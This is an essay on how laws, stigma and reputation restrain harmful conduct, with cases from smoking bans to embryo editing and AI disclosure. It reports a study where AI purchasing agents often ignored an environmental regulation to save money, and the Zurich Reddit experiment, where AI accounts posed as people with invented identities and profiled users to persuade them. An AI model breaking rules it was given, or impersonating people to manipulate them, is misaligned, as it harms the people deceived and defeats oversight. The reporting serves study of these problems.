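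Suppose every law-abiding person reports a lawbreaking partner. If 90% of people obey a moderate limit, a lawbreaker has a 90% chance of being reported. If the state then sets a limit so strict that only 40% obey it, the risk falls to 40%, which tempts more people to break the law. Acemoglu and Jackson found that stricter laws improve the behaviour of people who obey them but worsen the behaviour of those who don't. They concluded that tightening a law gradually can work better. Professional cycling had a similar problem, since riders who doped had good reason not to report each other.

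Officials may be reluctant too. In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan pointed out that police, prosecutors and jurors often share the norms that a law is meant to change. If the law treats what they consider a minor fault as a serious crime, they hesitate to arrest, charge or convict. Other people take their reluctance as a sign that the conduct is acceptable. Kahan recommended starting with a mild penalty that officials are willing to enforce. Regular enforcement makes the conduct look worse, so lawmakers can later raise the penalty. Students at the University of Virginia had a similar reason for replacing automatic expulsion with suspension.

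Mild penalties will not always be enough. Once all ten firms in the previous section's example were breaking the norm, only a heavy penalty restored compliance. Kahan's advice is probably better suited to conduct that people disagree about than to conduct that is very profitable.

An unpopular law can damage a norm for many years. Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson (2023) studied local taxes in England and Wales, where about 97% of people paid before 1990. The government then replaced a property-based tax with a poll tax that many people resented, and evasion rose to about 15%. The poll tax ended in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009. Councils where evasion had risen most recovered more slowly. Breaking the law seems to have weakened the norm of paying, even after the grievance had gone.

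### Smoking and drink-driving

England banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places, including pubs, in July 2007. The usual penalty for a smoker was only £50, yet nearly everyone complied. Support for restricting smoking in pubs had already grown in official surveys, from about half of adults in 1996 to about two-thirds in 2004.

John Tayu Lee, Stanton Glantz and Christopher Millett (2011) used surveys of about 54,000 people to separate the effect of the smoking ban from earlier trends. The share reporting smoking inside pubs or bars fell from 34% to 2% after the ban, far too sharp a drop for a gradual change in attitudes to explain. The ban changed where people smoked, but it did not speed up the decline in the share of adults who smoked, which had been under way since at least 2003.

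The share of people who reported smoking inside their homes also fell, from 65% to 55%. The ban did not apply there, so the law may have strengthened a norm beyond the places it covered. This is weaker evidence than the change in pubs, because smoking at home could have been declining anyway.

The Netherlands had more trouble with its ban on smoking in bars, which began in 2008. Many small bars ignored it, and in 2011 the government exempted small bars without staff. Courts later overturned the exemption. This fits the warnings about laws that get too far ahead of norms, although small bars also resisted because they feared losing customers.

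Britain's drink-driving law came before most of the change in attitudes. From October 1967, police could breath-test drivers, and driving above a fixed alcohol limit was a crime. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross (1973) found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two-thirds at first. They did not fall in the same way during commuting hours, when pubs were closed, so the law was probably responsible. It worked at first because drivers feared being caught, and the effect faded over the next few years as they learned that police tested few people.

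Drink-driving later became much less acceptable, and annual drink-driving deaths in Britain fell from more than 1,600 in 1979 to about 250 in 2010. Police testing and publicity campaigns also changed over that period, and cars became safer, so these totals do not show how much the changing norm contributed.

Scotland is a cleaner test of changing the law alone. In December 2014 it lowered its alcohol limit from 80 to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, while England and Wales kept the old limit. Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues (2019) found no reduction in accidents relative to England and Wales, and suggested that weak enforcement was one reason. A stricter limit may signal a stronger norm, but in Scotland that signal evidently did little by itself to reduce accidents.

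### Rules and social pressure on AI agents

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether government rules or social pressure affected these agents more. The researchers gave 12 language models the role of "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a fictional company's chat system, with instructions to be helpful and careful with money. An employee asked Penny which of five vendors to buy printer toner from.

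The three vendors without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. Penny's instructions also mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The researchers counted the choice of a certified vendor as compliance. They ran each condition 25 times per model and used another language model to identify Penny's choice.

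The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the penalty. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible". They assumed this meant a 20% chance, which would make the expected penalty $480, far less than the $2,400 saved by choosing the cheapest vendor. In separate tests, the instructions also described criticism from community groups, competitors adopting the certificate, or press coverage naming companies that had not used certified suppliers.

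| Instructions to the agent | Average compliance, no fine | Average compliance, small fine |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | 69% | 45% |
| Industry practice | 80% | 64% |
| Media coverage | 92% | 73% |
| Community pressure | 94% | 82% |

With no regulation or social pressure, compliance was between 0% and 8%. The small fine lowered average compliance in all four conditions, much as the fine did in Haifa. Okamoto and colleagues think the fine turned a prohibition into a price. But the sentence that told the agent about the fine also said an audit was unlikely, so the agent may have inferred that the expected penalty for breaking the rule was low. With a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit, average compliance with the regulation rose to 92%.

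Two problems weaken the comparison with social pressure. First, the regulation in these tests was vaguely worded and informed the company of the rule without telling it to comply. When the instructions plainly required certified vendors and mentioned no fine, compliance ranged from 83% to 100%. Second, the paper is inconsistent about whether social pressure replaced the regulation. One caption suggests it did, but the description of the prompts places the regulation after the social pressure. If the prompts contained both, the experiment compared law alone with law plus social pressure.

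The passages about social pressure also included hints about what Penny's employer wanted. In the media version, the public relations team had asked departments to be thoughtful about suppliers. In the community version, company leaders had raised the issue at a staff meeting. An agent could therefore have chosen a certified vendor to please its employer rather than the community.

The experiment is evidence of how sensitive agents are to wording, but it doesn't show how companies behave. With no fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied every time when the regulation "expects" companies to use certified vendors, but only 8% of the time when it "recommends" them. Unlike a real company, Penny had no money to lose, no customers who might leave and no regulator to face, and its choice affected nobody. A company would also have managers and lawyers who could check the rule, negotiate with vendors or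 weigh the damage from a scandal.

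## Has reputation restrained dangerous industries and research?

Reputation has restrained dangerous conduct mainly where the victims could take their business elsewhere, or where disapproval was backed by someone who could stop the work. Companies that deceive their investors or customers lose a great deal of trust, and money with it, but those that harm people who are neither, for example by polluting a river, usually lose little beyond what courts and regulators make them pay.

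### Cheated customers and harmed strangers

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. Reputational loss here means the earnings a company can expect to lose because customers buy less and lenders and suppliers demand better terms.

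Nobody can observe that loss directly, so the researchers estimated it from share prices. For each dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's market value, the company lost about $4.08 when the truth came out. One dollar of this reversed the inflation, and expected legal penalties made up another $0.36. The researchers attributed the remaining $2.71 or so to lost reputation. Because this figure is a remainder, it also includes any error in the other two and any loss from investors learning that the business was weaker than they had thought.

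*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) used a similar method on companies that broke environmental laws. The companies' share prices also fell, but by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Most of the table's environmental figures come from a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

| | Financial misrepresentation | Environmental violations |
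|---|---|---|
| Sample | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000 |
| Main victims | Investors and lenders | Neighbours and the wider public |
| Average legal cost | $23.5 million | $13.2 million in fines or damages; $93.6 million for clean-up or compliance, where known |
| Reputational loss | More than 7.5 times the legal penalties | About a fifth of the fall in share value, and statistically indistinguishable from zero |

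The polluters' legal costs averaged 2.26% of their market value, while their shares fell by an average of only 0.62%. The size of the fall was related to the eventual fine or damages, but not to the type of harm. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. With more recent data, share prices fell by even less, and there was still no significant reputational loss on average.

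These studies compare different companies and different laws. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) made a closer comparison, using penalties that British financial regulators imposed on companies. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but they found no such loss when it had harmed third parties.

Self-interest probably explains most of this difference. A lender who learns that a company's accounts were false has reason to doubt the next set, and will charge more interest whatever he thinks of the company's morals. A manufacturer that buys a solvent gets the same product whether or not the plant that made it has poisoned a river. The people downstream may care a great deal, but they probably have no business to withdraw from the plant. When the harm falls on third parties, then, *S* in the first section's inequality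 tends to be small, and the legal term has to supply most of the deterrence.

Some later research finds a stronger reaction to environmental harm. Caroline Flammer (2013) studied news about American companies' environmental conduct from 1980 to 2009. Share prices fell after reports of harmful conduct, with larger falls in later years. However, investors may have expected fines as well as lost customers.

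Drivers' reaction to BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 is better evidence of disapproval, because a driver has no reason to care what BP will owe in fines. Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings (2020) found that BP-branded petrol stations sold 4.2% less fuel in the month after the spill and earned 2.9 cents less on each gallon. So customers do sometimes punish a company for harming strangers. But the loss of sales was modest for one of the largest oil spills in history. Independent owners ran most of the stations, so part of the punishment fell on people who had nothing to do with the spill. Prices held up better where BP had spent more on advertising itself as green.

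### The chemical industry's promise

Even if outsiders rarely punish a polluter, other companies in its industry might. They have a motive, because the public often blames a whole industry for one company's accident. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

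The industry's American trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox quote a board member who called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

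King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that 3,606 plants had to file with the US government from 1987 to 1996. Since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they calculated each plant's emissions as

*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and *w* is that chemical's toxicity weight. The weight was 1 for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 1/5,000 for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

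Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than before. In the main analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that membership made companies worse is therefore weak, and King and Lenox found no sign that it made them better.

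Two objections deserve some weight. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic emissions are also only one of the programme's concerns, and members could have made more progress on others, such as preparing for emergencies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

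They suggest that the result was poor because membership protected companies with bad records. Such a company could join, gain some respectability and change little, because outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. The programme has since become stricter. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* says that companies must now have outside auditors confirm that they meet the programme's requirements.

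### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined all the operators.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other plants, who watch operators at work for about two weeks and can recognise bad practice. INPO then gives the plant a rating. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant sits among peers who know its rating. Ratings also affect what a company pays for insurance.

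The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this system with its power to close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Its importance became clear at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, whose managers INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

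| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | Every American nuclear operator |
| Competition between members | Often direct | Limited, because the state regulated electricity prices |
| Who checked performance | The company itself | Visiting teams with staff from other plants |
| Who saw how members compared | Nobody outside could easily tell | All the chief executives |
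| Cost of a poor result | Gentle pressure | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and possibly the regulator's attention |

Rees judged INPO highly successful. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. Both INPO's peer reviewers and the NRC missed acid damage to the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered it in 2002, when the acid had eaten a hole the size of a football.

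We can't tell which difference mattered most, because there are only two schemes and they differ in many ways. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. INPO's secrecy is harder to judge, because it probably made plant staff more candid with their visitors but also meant that the public had to trust a body that the industry paid for.

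### A pause that became a condition of funding

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any accident happened. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974, eleven leading researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They were giving up work of their own, which made the request more persuasive. As far as anyone knows, other laboratories complied.

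About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

The next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Laboratories had to follow them to keep their NIH grants. The guidelines did not bind companies using their own money, though several said they would comply. The NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, after years of work had produced no sign of the feared harm.

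The funding rules helped when a researcher did not comply. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost research grants and resigned as head of his division. Working abroad did not protect him, because his funding and position were in the United States.

Asilomar had several advantages. The field was small, the pause lasted only months, and there was almost no biotechnology industry to lose money from it. The organisers also kept to laboratory safety and left out harder questions, such as whether anyone should alter human beings.

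### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Heritable edits like these affect both the child and the child's descendants, none of whom can consent.

Rob Reich cited this case as an example of ostracism. Within days, more than 100 scientists in China had signed a statement calling He's experiment crazy. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison that December. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally because China had guidelines against such pregnancies but no specific crime until 2021.

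Disapproval did not prevent the births. He Jiankui kept the work largely secret, and several American scientists who knew about it did not raise the alarm publicly, although some had advised him against it. They kept quiet much as the cyclists who knew about doping did, except that the scientists had little to gain from silence.

But disapproval afterwards reduced the reward for such work in every country, which a prison sentence in one country could not do. He had prepared videos to present the births to the world and seems to have expected acclaim. Much of what a scientist gains from being first is the esteem of other scientists, so their condemnation took away most of the reward, both for him and for anyone who might have wanted to be next. In the terms of the inequality, stigma lowered *G* as well as raising *S*. This works only while the rewards come from other scientists.

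### Embryo editing finds investors

Since 2025, several American companies have tried to make embryo editing a business. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her company, Manhattan Genomics, wanted to do this "in the light". Manhattan Genomics had closed by April 2026 after a dispute between its founders. A rival, Bootstrap Bio, had also closed, and its chief executive said he could not interest enough investors. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that a third company, Preventive, started with $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which was testing its methods on cells in New York in September 2026.

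American law currently stops these companies from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that forbids the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve such embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society, who thinks the rider has "held a line" and bought time for debate. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing methods, also prohibits licensees by contract from using them for heritable changes.

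Each of these barriers has gaps. Congress has to renew the rider every year. Bootstrap Bio talked of running trials on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, says in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get round the federal prohibition, though her company says it will work only in the United States and comply with the law.

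Most scientists who speak publicly still disapprove of making gene-edited babies. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov called it "absolutely beyond the pale" in an interview with the radio station KQED. In 2025, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy jointly asked for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. But disapproval seems weaker for research on embryos that nobody intends to implant. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes new experiments on single-cell human embryos and some scientists' fears about where they will lead.

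Money has probably weakened the stigma against planning for edited babies. Preventive's advisers include a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University and a co-inventor of one of the methods that the Broad Institute licenses. It is less clear that money has weakened the stigma against producing edited babies, because WIRED still counted only three known edited children in 2026, all from He's experiment. Bootstrap Bio's failure is weak evidence that investors fear the stigma, since the law or the science could equally have put them off.

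The size of the market for heritable editing may matter more in the long run. Parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one. A 2019 analysis that Undark cites estimated that couples who could not do this account for fewer than a dozen American births a year across 19 single-gene disorders. A company that needs more customers than that has a reason to offer to make children cleverer or taller, the use many scientists fear most. One founder told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that heritable editing was only for enhancement.

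### What AI development shares with these cases

Frontier AI companies resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are only a few of them, and a disaster at one could expose the rest to public anger and new laws. Their engineers could recognise careless practice at another company far more easily than a customer could. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients may not be customers who can take their business elsewhere, so the evidence on polluters is a better guide to the reputational damage than the evidence on accounting fraud.

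However, nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost nothing by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so letting a rival's staff watch them work for two weeks is awkward. The United States also has no regulator that licenses and inspects frontier models as the NRC does reactors, so anyone who proposes an INPO for AI has to explain what would take the NRC's place.

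AI researchers are a fairly close community, as biologists were in 1975. But frontier companies fund their work with private investment and sales, so no public funder can make good conduct a condition of the money, and a researcher shunned by academic colleagues can still earn a very good living. These companies would lose far more from a pause than Berg and his colleagues did. A pause would also be harder to define. It is clear whether a doctor has implanted an edited embryo, but a new AI model is usually one more step beyond the last, and experts disagree about which step would be too dangerous.

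## Can stigma deter deceptive uses of AI?

Stigma can deter a deceptive use of AI when somebody can recognise the deception and the deceiver has a reputation to lose, but often at least one of these conditions is missing. Many people also disapprove of using AI at all, so someone who admits using it may be worse off than someone who keeps quiet.

### Four practices

Deceptive deployment includes at least four practices, and different people are in a position to discover each one.

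| Practice | Who is deceived | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A bot poses as a person | The people who talk to it | The operator's staff and sometimes the platform; users mostly when the bot makes a mistake |
| Someone presents AI-made work as human | Readers, employers, examiners or buyers | Colleagues, people who know the author's usual style, and anyone with a good detector |
| An advertiser uses synthetic people or reviews | Shoppers | The brand and its agency; review sites that can compare thousands of posts |
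| A company makes false claims about what its AI product does | Customers and investors | Its engineers from the start; customers once the product fails |

Stigma should work best against false claims about products, because the victims are customers and investors, who can take their money elsewhere. But companies often lie by claiming to use AI when they don't, rather than by hiding that they do. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers were entering them by hand. AI was the selling point, so disapproval of AI would have given him no reason to deceive them.

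Fake reviews are closer to the unlabelled advertisements described earlier, since each shopper loses too little to investigate. A fake review also could not be labelled as invented and still persuade anyone. Much AI-made work, by contrast, would be acceptable with a label, so whether people are honest about it depends on what they would lose by labelling it.

### When hiding AI use pays

Consider a designer who has used AI for a client's logo. Let *S* be the standing she loses if clients learn that she used AI, and *D* the further loss if they also learn that she hid it. (In the first section, *S* stood for the whole social loss.) If she discloses, she loses *S* for certain. If she conceals, she loses *S* + *D*, but only with probability *q*, the chance that someone finds out. Concealment therefore pays when

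*q* < *S* / (*S* + *D*)

If *S* is 10 and *D* is 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. A designer who thinks she has a 20% chance of exposure expects to lose 8 by hiding her use of AI and 10 by admitting it.

| Loss for using AI (*S*) | Extra loss for hiding it (*D*) | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 5 | 30 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
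| 30 | 30 | 50% |

More disapproval of AI makes people less honest about using it unless disapproval of hiding it rises as well. It also deters the wrong people. Suppose that using AI saves the designer work worth 8. She would lose 10 by using it openly, so she wouldn't do that. If she used it secretly, with a 10% chance of exposure, her expected loss would be only 4, so she would still gain. The disapproval therefore makes her give up AI only if she refuses to deceive clients.

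### What people lose by admitting it

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants put less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure used softer wording, such as saying that a person had checked the output or that AI had only proofread the text.

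Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. *D* is therefore above zero, which gives people some reason to be honest. But the threshold depends on the ratio of *D* to *S*. If exposure only doubled the loss of trust, anyone who thought the chance of exposure was below 50% would still expect to lose less trust by concealing their AI use.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons. Disclosure made the work seem less typical of how people do such a job, the person less committed to it, and the result less authentic. They warn that these reactions can encourage people to hide their use of AI and penalise those who comply with a disclosure rule.

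Colleagues make similar judgements. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did. In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that employees who got help from AI seemed lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real money at stake, participants who did not use AI were less likely to hire AI users.

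Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, found that reviewers penalized engineers for using AI even when the work was identical. They showed reviewers the same computer code and varied only the account of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated his or her competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Many workers seem to have concluded that it is safer to hide their use of AI. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. Stigma may not have been the reason, since some employers ban AI tools and other workers may see no need to disclose their use. But in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Jessica Reif said she began her research after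 employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, not because of its output.

### What scientists declare

Scientific publishing is a good place to measure concealment, because most journals require authors to disclose AI use and anyone can search the published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI help with writing.

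The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that declared it. That ratio is rough because they searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, while many journals ask for the statement just before the references. They also could not tell light editing, which some policies exempt, from wholesale generation. He and Bu described authors' silence as partly a cautious approach, but Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie".

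Cancer journals provide a closer comparison, because their publisher could compare authors' declarations of AI use with its own checks for AI text. The American Association for Cancer Research found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, although the publisher required it. In the first half of 2025, the association flagged 36% of abstracts, but authors declared AI use in only 9% of submissions, so at least 27% of submissions were flagged but undeclared.

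Disclosure rates are much higher in other fields. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled articles from engineering journals. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) searched economics working papers, which authors circulate before journal publication. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) studied papers for the computer science conferences EMNLP and ICLR.

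| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, early 2025 (He and Bu) | 0.43% |
| Engineering journals, 2025 (Cokyasar) | 3.7% |
| Submissions to cancer journals, first half of 2025 | 9% |
| Economics working papers, July to October 2026 (Fourie) | About 20% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 64% |

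The seventeenfold gap in disclosure rates between computer scientists and engineers probably reflects more than differences in honesty. The studies searched in different ways, and AI use differs between fields and grew over the period. How a publisher asks also seems to matter a great deal. Four in five of the engineering disclosures came from a single publisher. ICLR told authors that it could reject a paper for undisclosed AI use, and most submissions included a disclosure statement. When most authors disclose, a statement no longer makes an author stand out, so *S* should fall too.

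But widespread disclosure can be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who rated disclosure most necessary when AI had helped to design the research or had done most of a task, and least necessary for uses like improving readability. In the 13,867 statements from the two conferences, authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. They may be disclosing the uses that are least likely to count against them. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) suggests that this would be sensible, at least when AI systems assess the papers. These reviewers did not penalise papers for disclosing AI assistance, but some penalised papers for disclosing that an AI agent had run the experiments, and all penalised papers for disclosing that AI had done all the work.

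Economists seem more forthcoming about research tasks. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify covered work such as coding, data preparation or analysis. Fourie's own paper says one AI model drafted its text, another coordinated the revision and a third helped with the code.

### How good are the detectors?

Early AI-text detectors were poor evidence for accusing someone of using AI. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as AI-written.

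The best current tools are far better. The cancer association used one from Pangram Labs. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested it on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 40 (0.22%). At that false-positive rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024 would be mistakes, or just under 1%.

Other checks have been less reassuring. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in the journal *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025. But it had also flagged as many as 2.2% in some months before AI tools became popular. If its error rate were still that high, about a fifth of the flags in March 2025 would be false. That many false flags would be tolerable when estimating a trend, but not when deciding whether to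 punish an author.

Testing a detector on old papers also shows only how often it wrongly flags human-written text, not how much AI-written text it misses. Even a detector that works perfectly on prose would miss AI-written code and ideas that came from a chatbot. Fourie's detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven economics papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any AI use.

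Evanko and Di Natale's detector could not distinguish a text that AI had written from one it had translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI, so if readers treat every flag as a sign of cheating, much of the stigma will fall on people who used AI to write in a foreign language, a use that many journals allow.

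Better detection raises *q* only if someone acts on it. When the association banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, detections in their reports fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then began rising again. (The published abstract reports a fall of more than 50%, but those counts give about 26%.) Reviewers apparently took the ban less seriously after seeing that breaking it had few consequences.

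### The Zurich experiment

A deception can become known without anyone detecting it if the deceivers confess. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had been running AI accounts for about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed bots.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models produced sixteen possible replies to a post, another model picked the most promising, and one of 34 accounts published it after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. That model was falsely told that users had given informed consent, and was instructed not to worry about ethics.

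Many replies described invented lives. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another to be a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments moderators later released made a first-person claim to some identity.

The accounts were apparently persuasive. Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts received 137. The researchers' draft gave success rates of 17% and 18% for two versions of the experiment, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Those higher rates presumably cover only some of the accounts' 1,783 comments, since 137 deltas would be under 8% of the total.

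Users reportedly did not notice. Reddit removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, but the moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on 26 April. In their post, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, they say that the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

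Others soon criticized the experiment too. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab on online communities, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the experiment was morally and legally wrong.

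The formal sanctions were light. The university gave the lead researcher a warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to follow the forum's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, prepared legal demands. Swissinfo reported that a data-protection official was considering whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

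Public disapproval went further than the university had. Within days of the moderators' post, the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data. Publication is much of what an academic gains from an experiment, so the researchers lost a large part of their reward, as He Jiankui did when scientists condemned him.

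Yet the stigma did not attach to any named researcher. The university would not identify them or even their department, and the moderators removed comments that speculated about who they were. In Goffman's terms, the university was discredited, while the researchers remained only discreditable.

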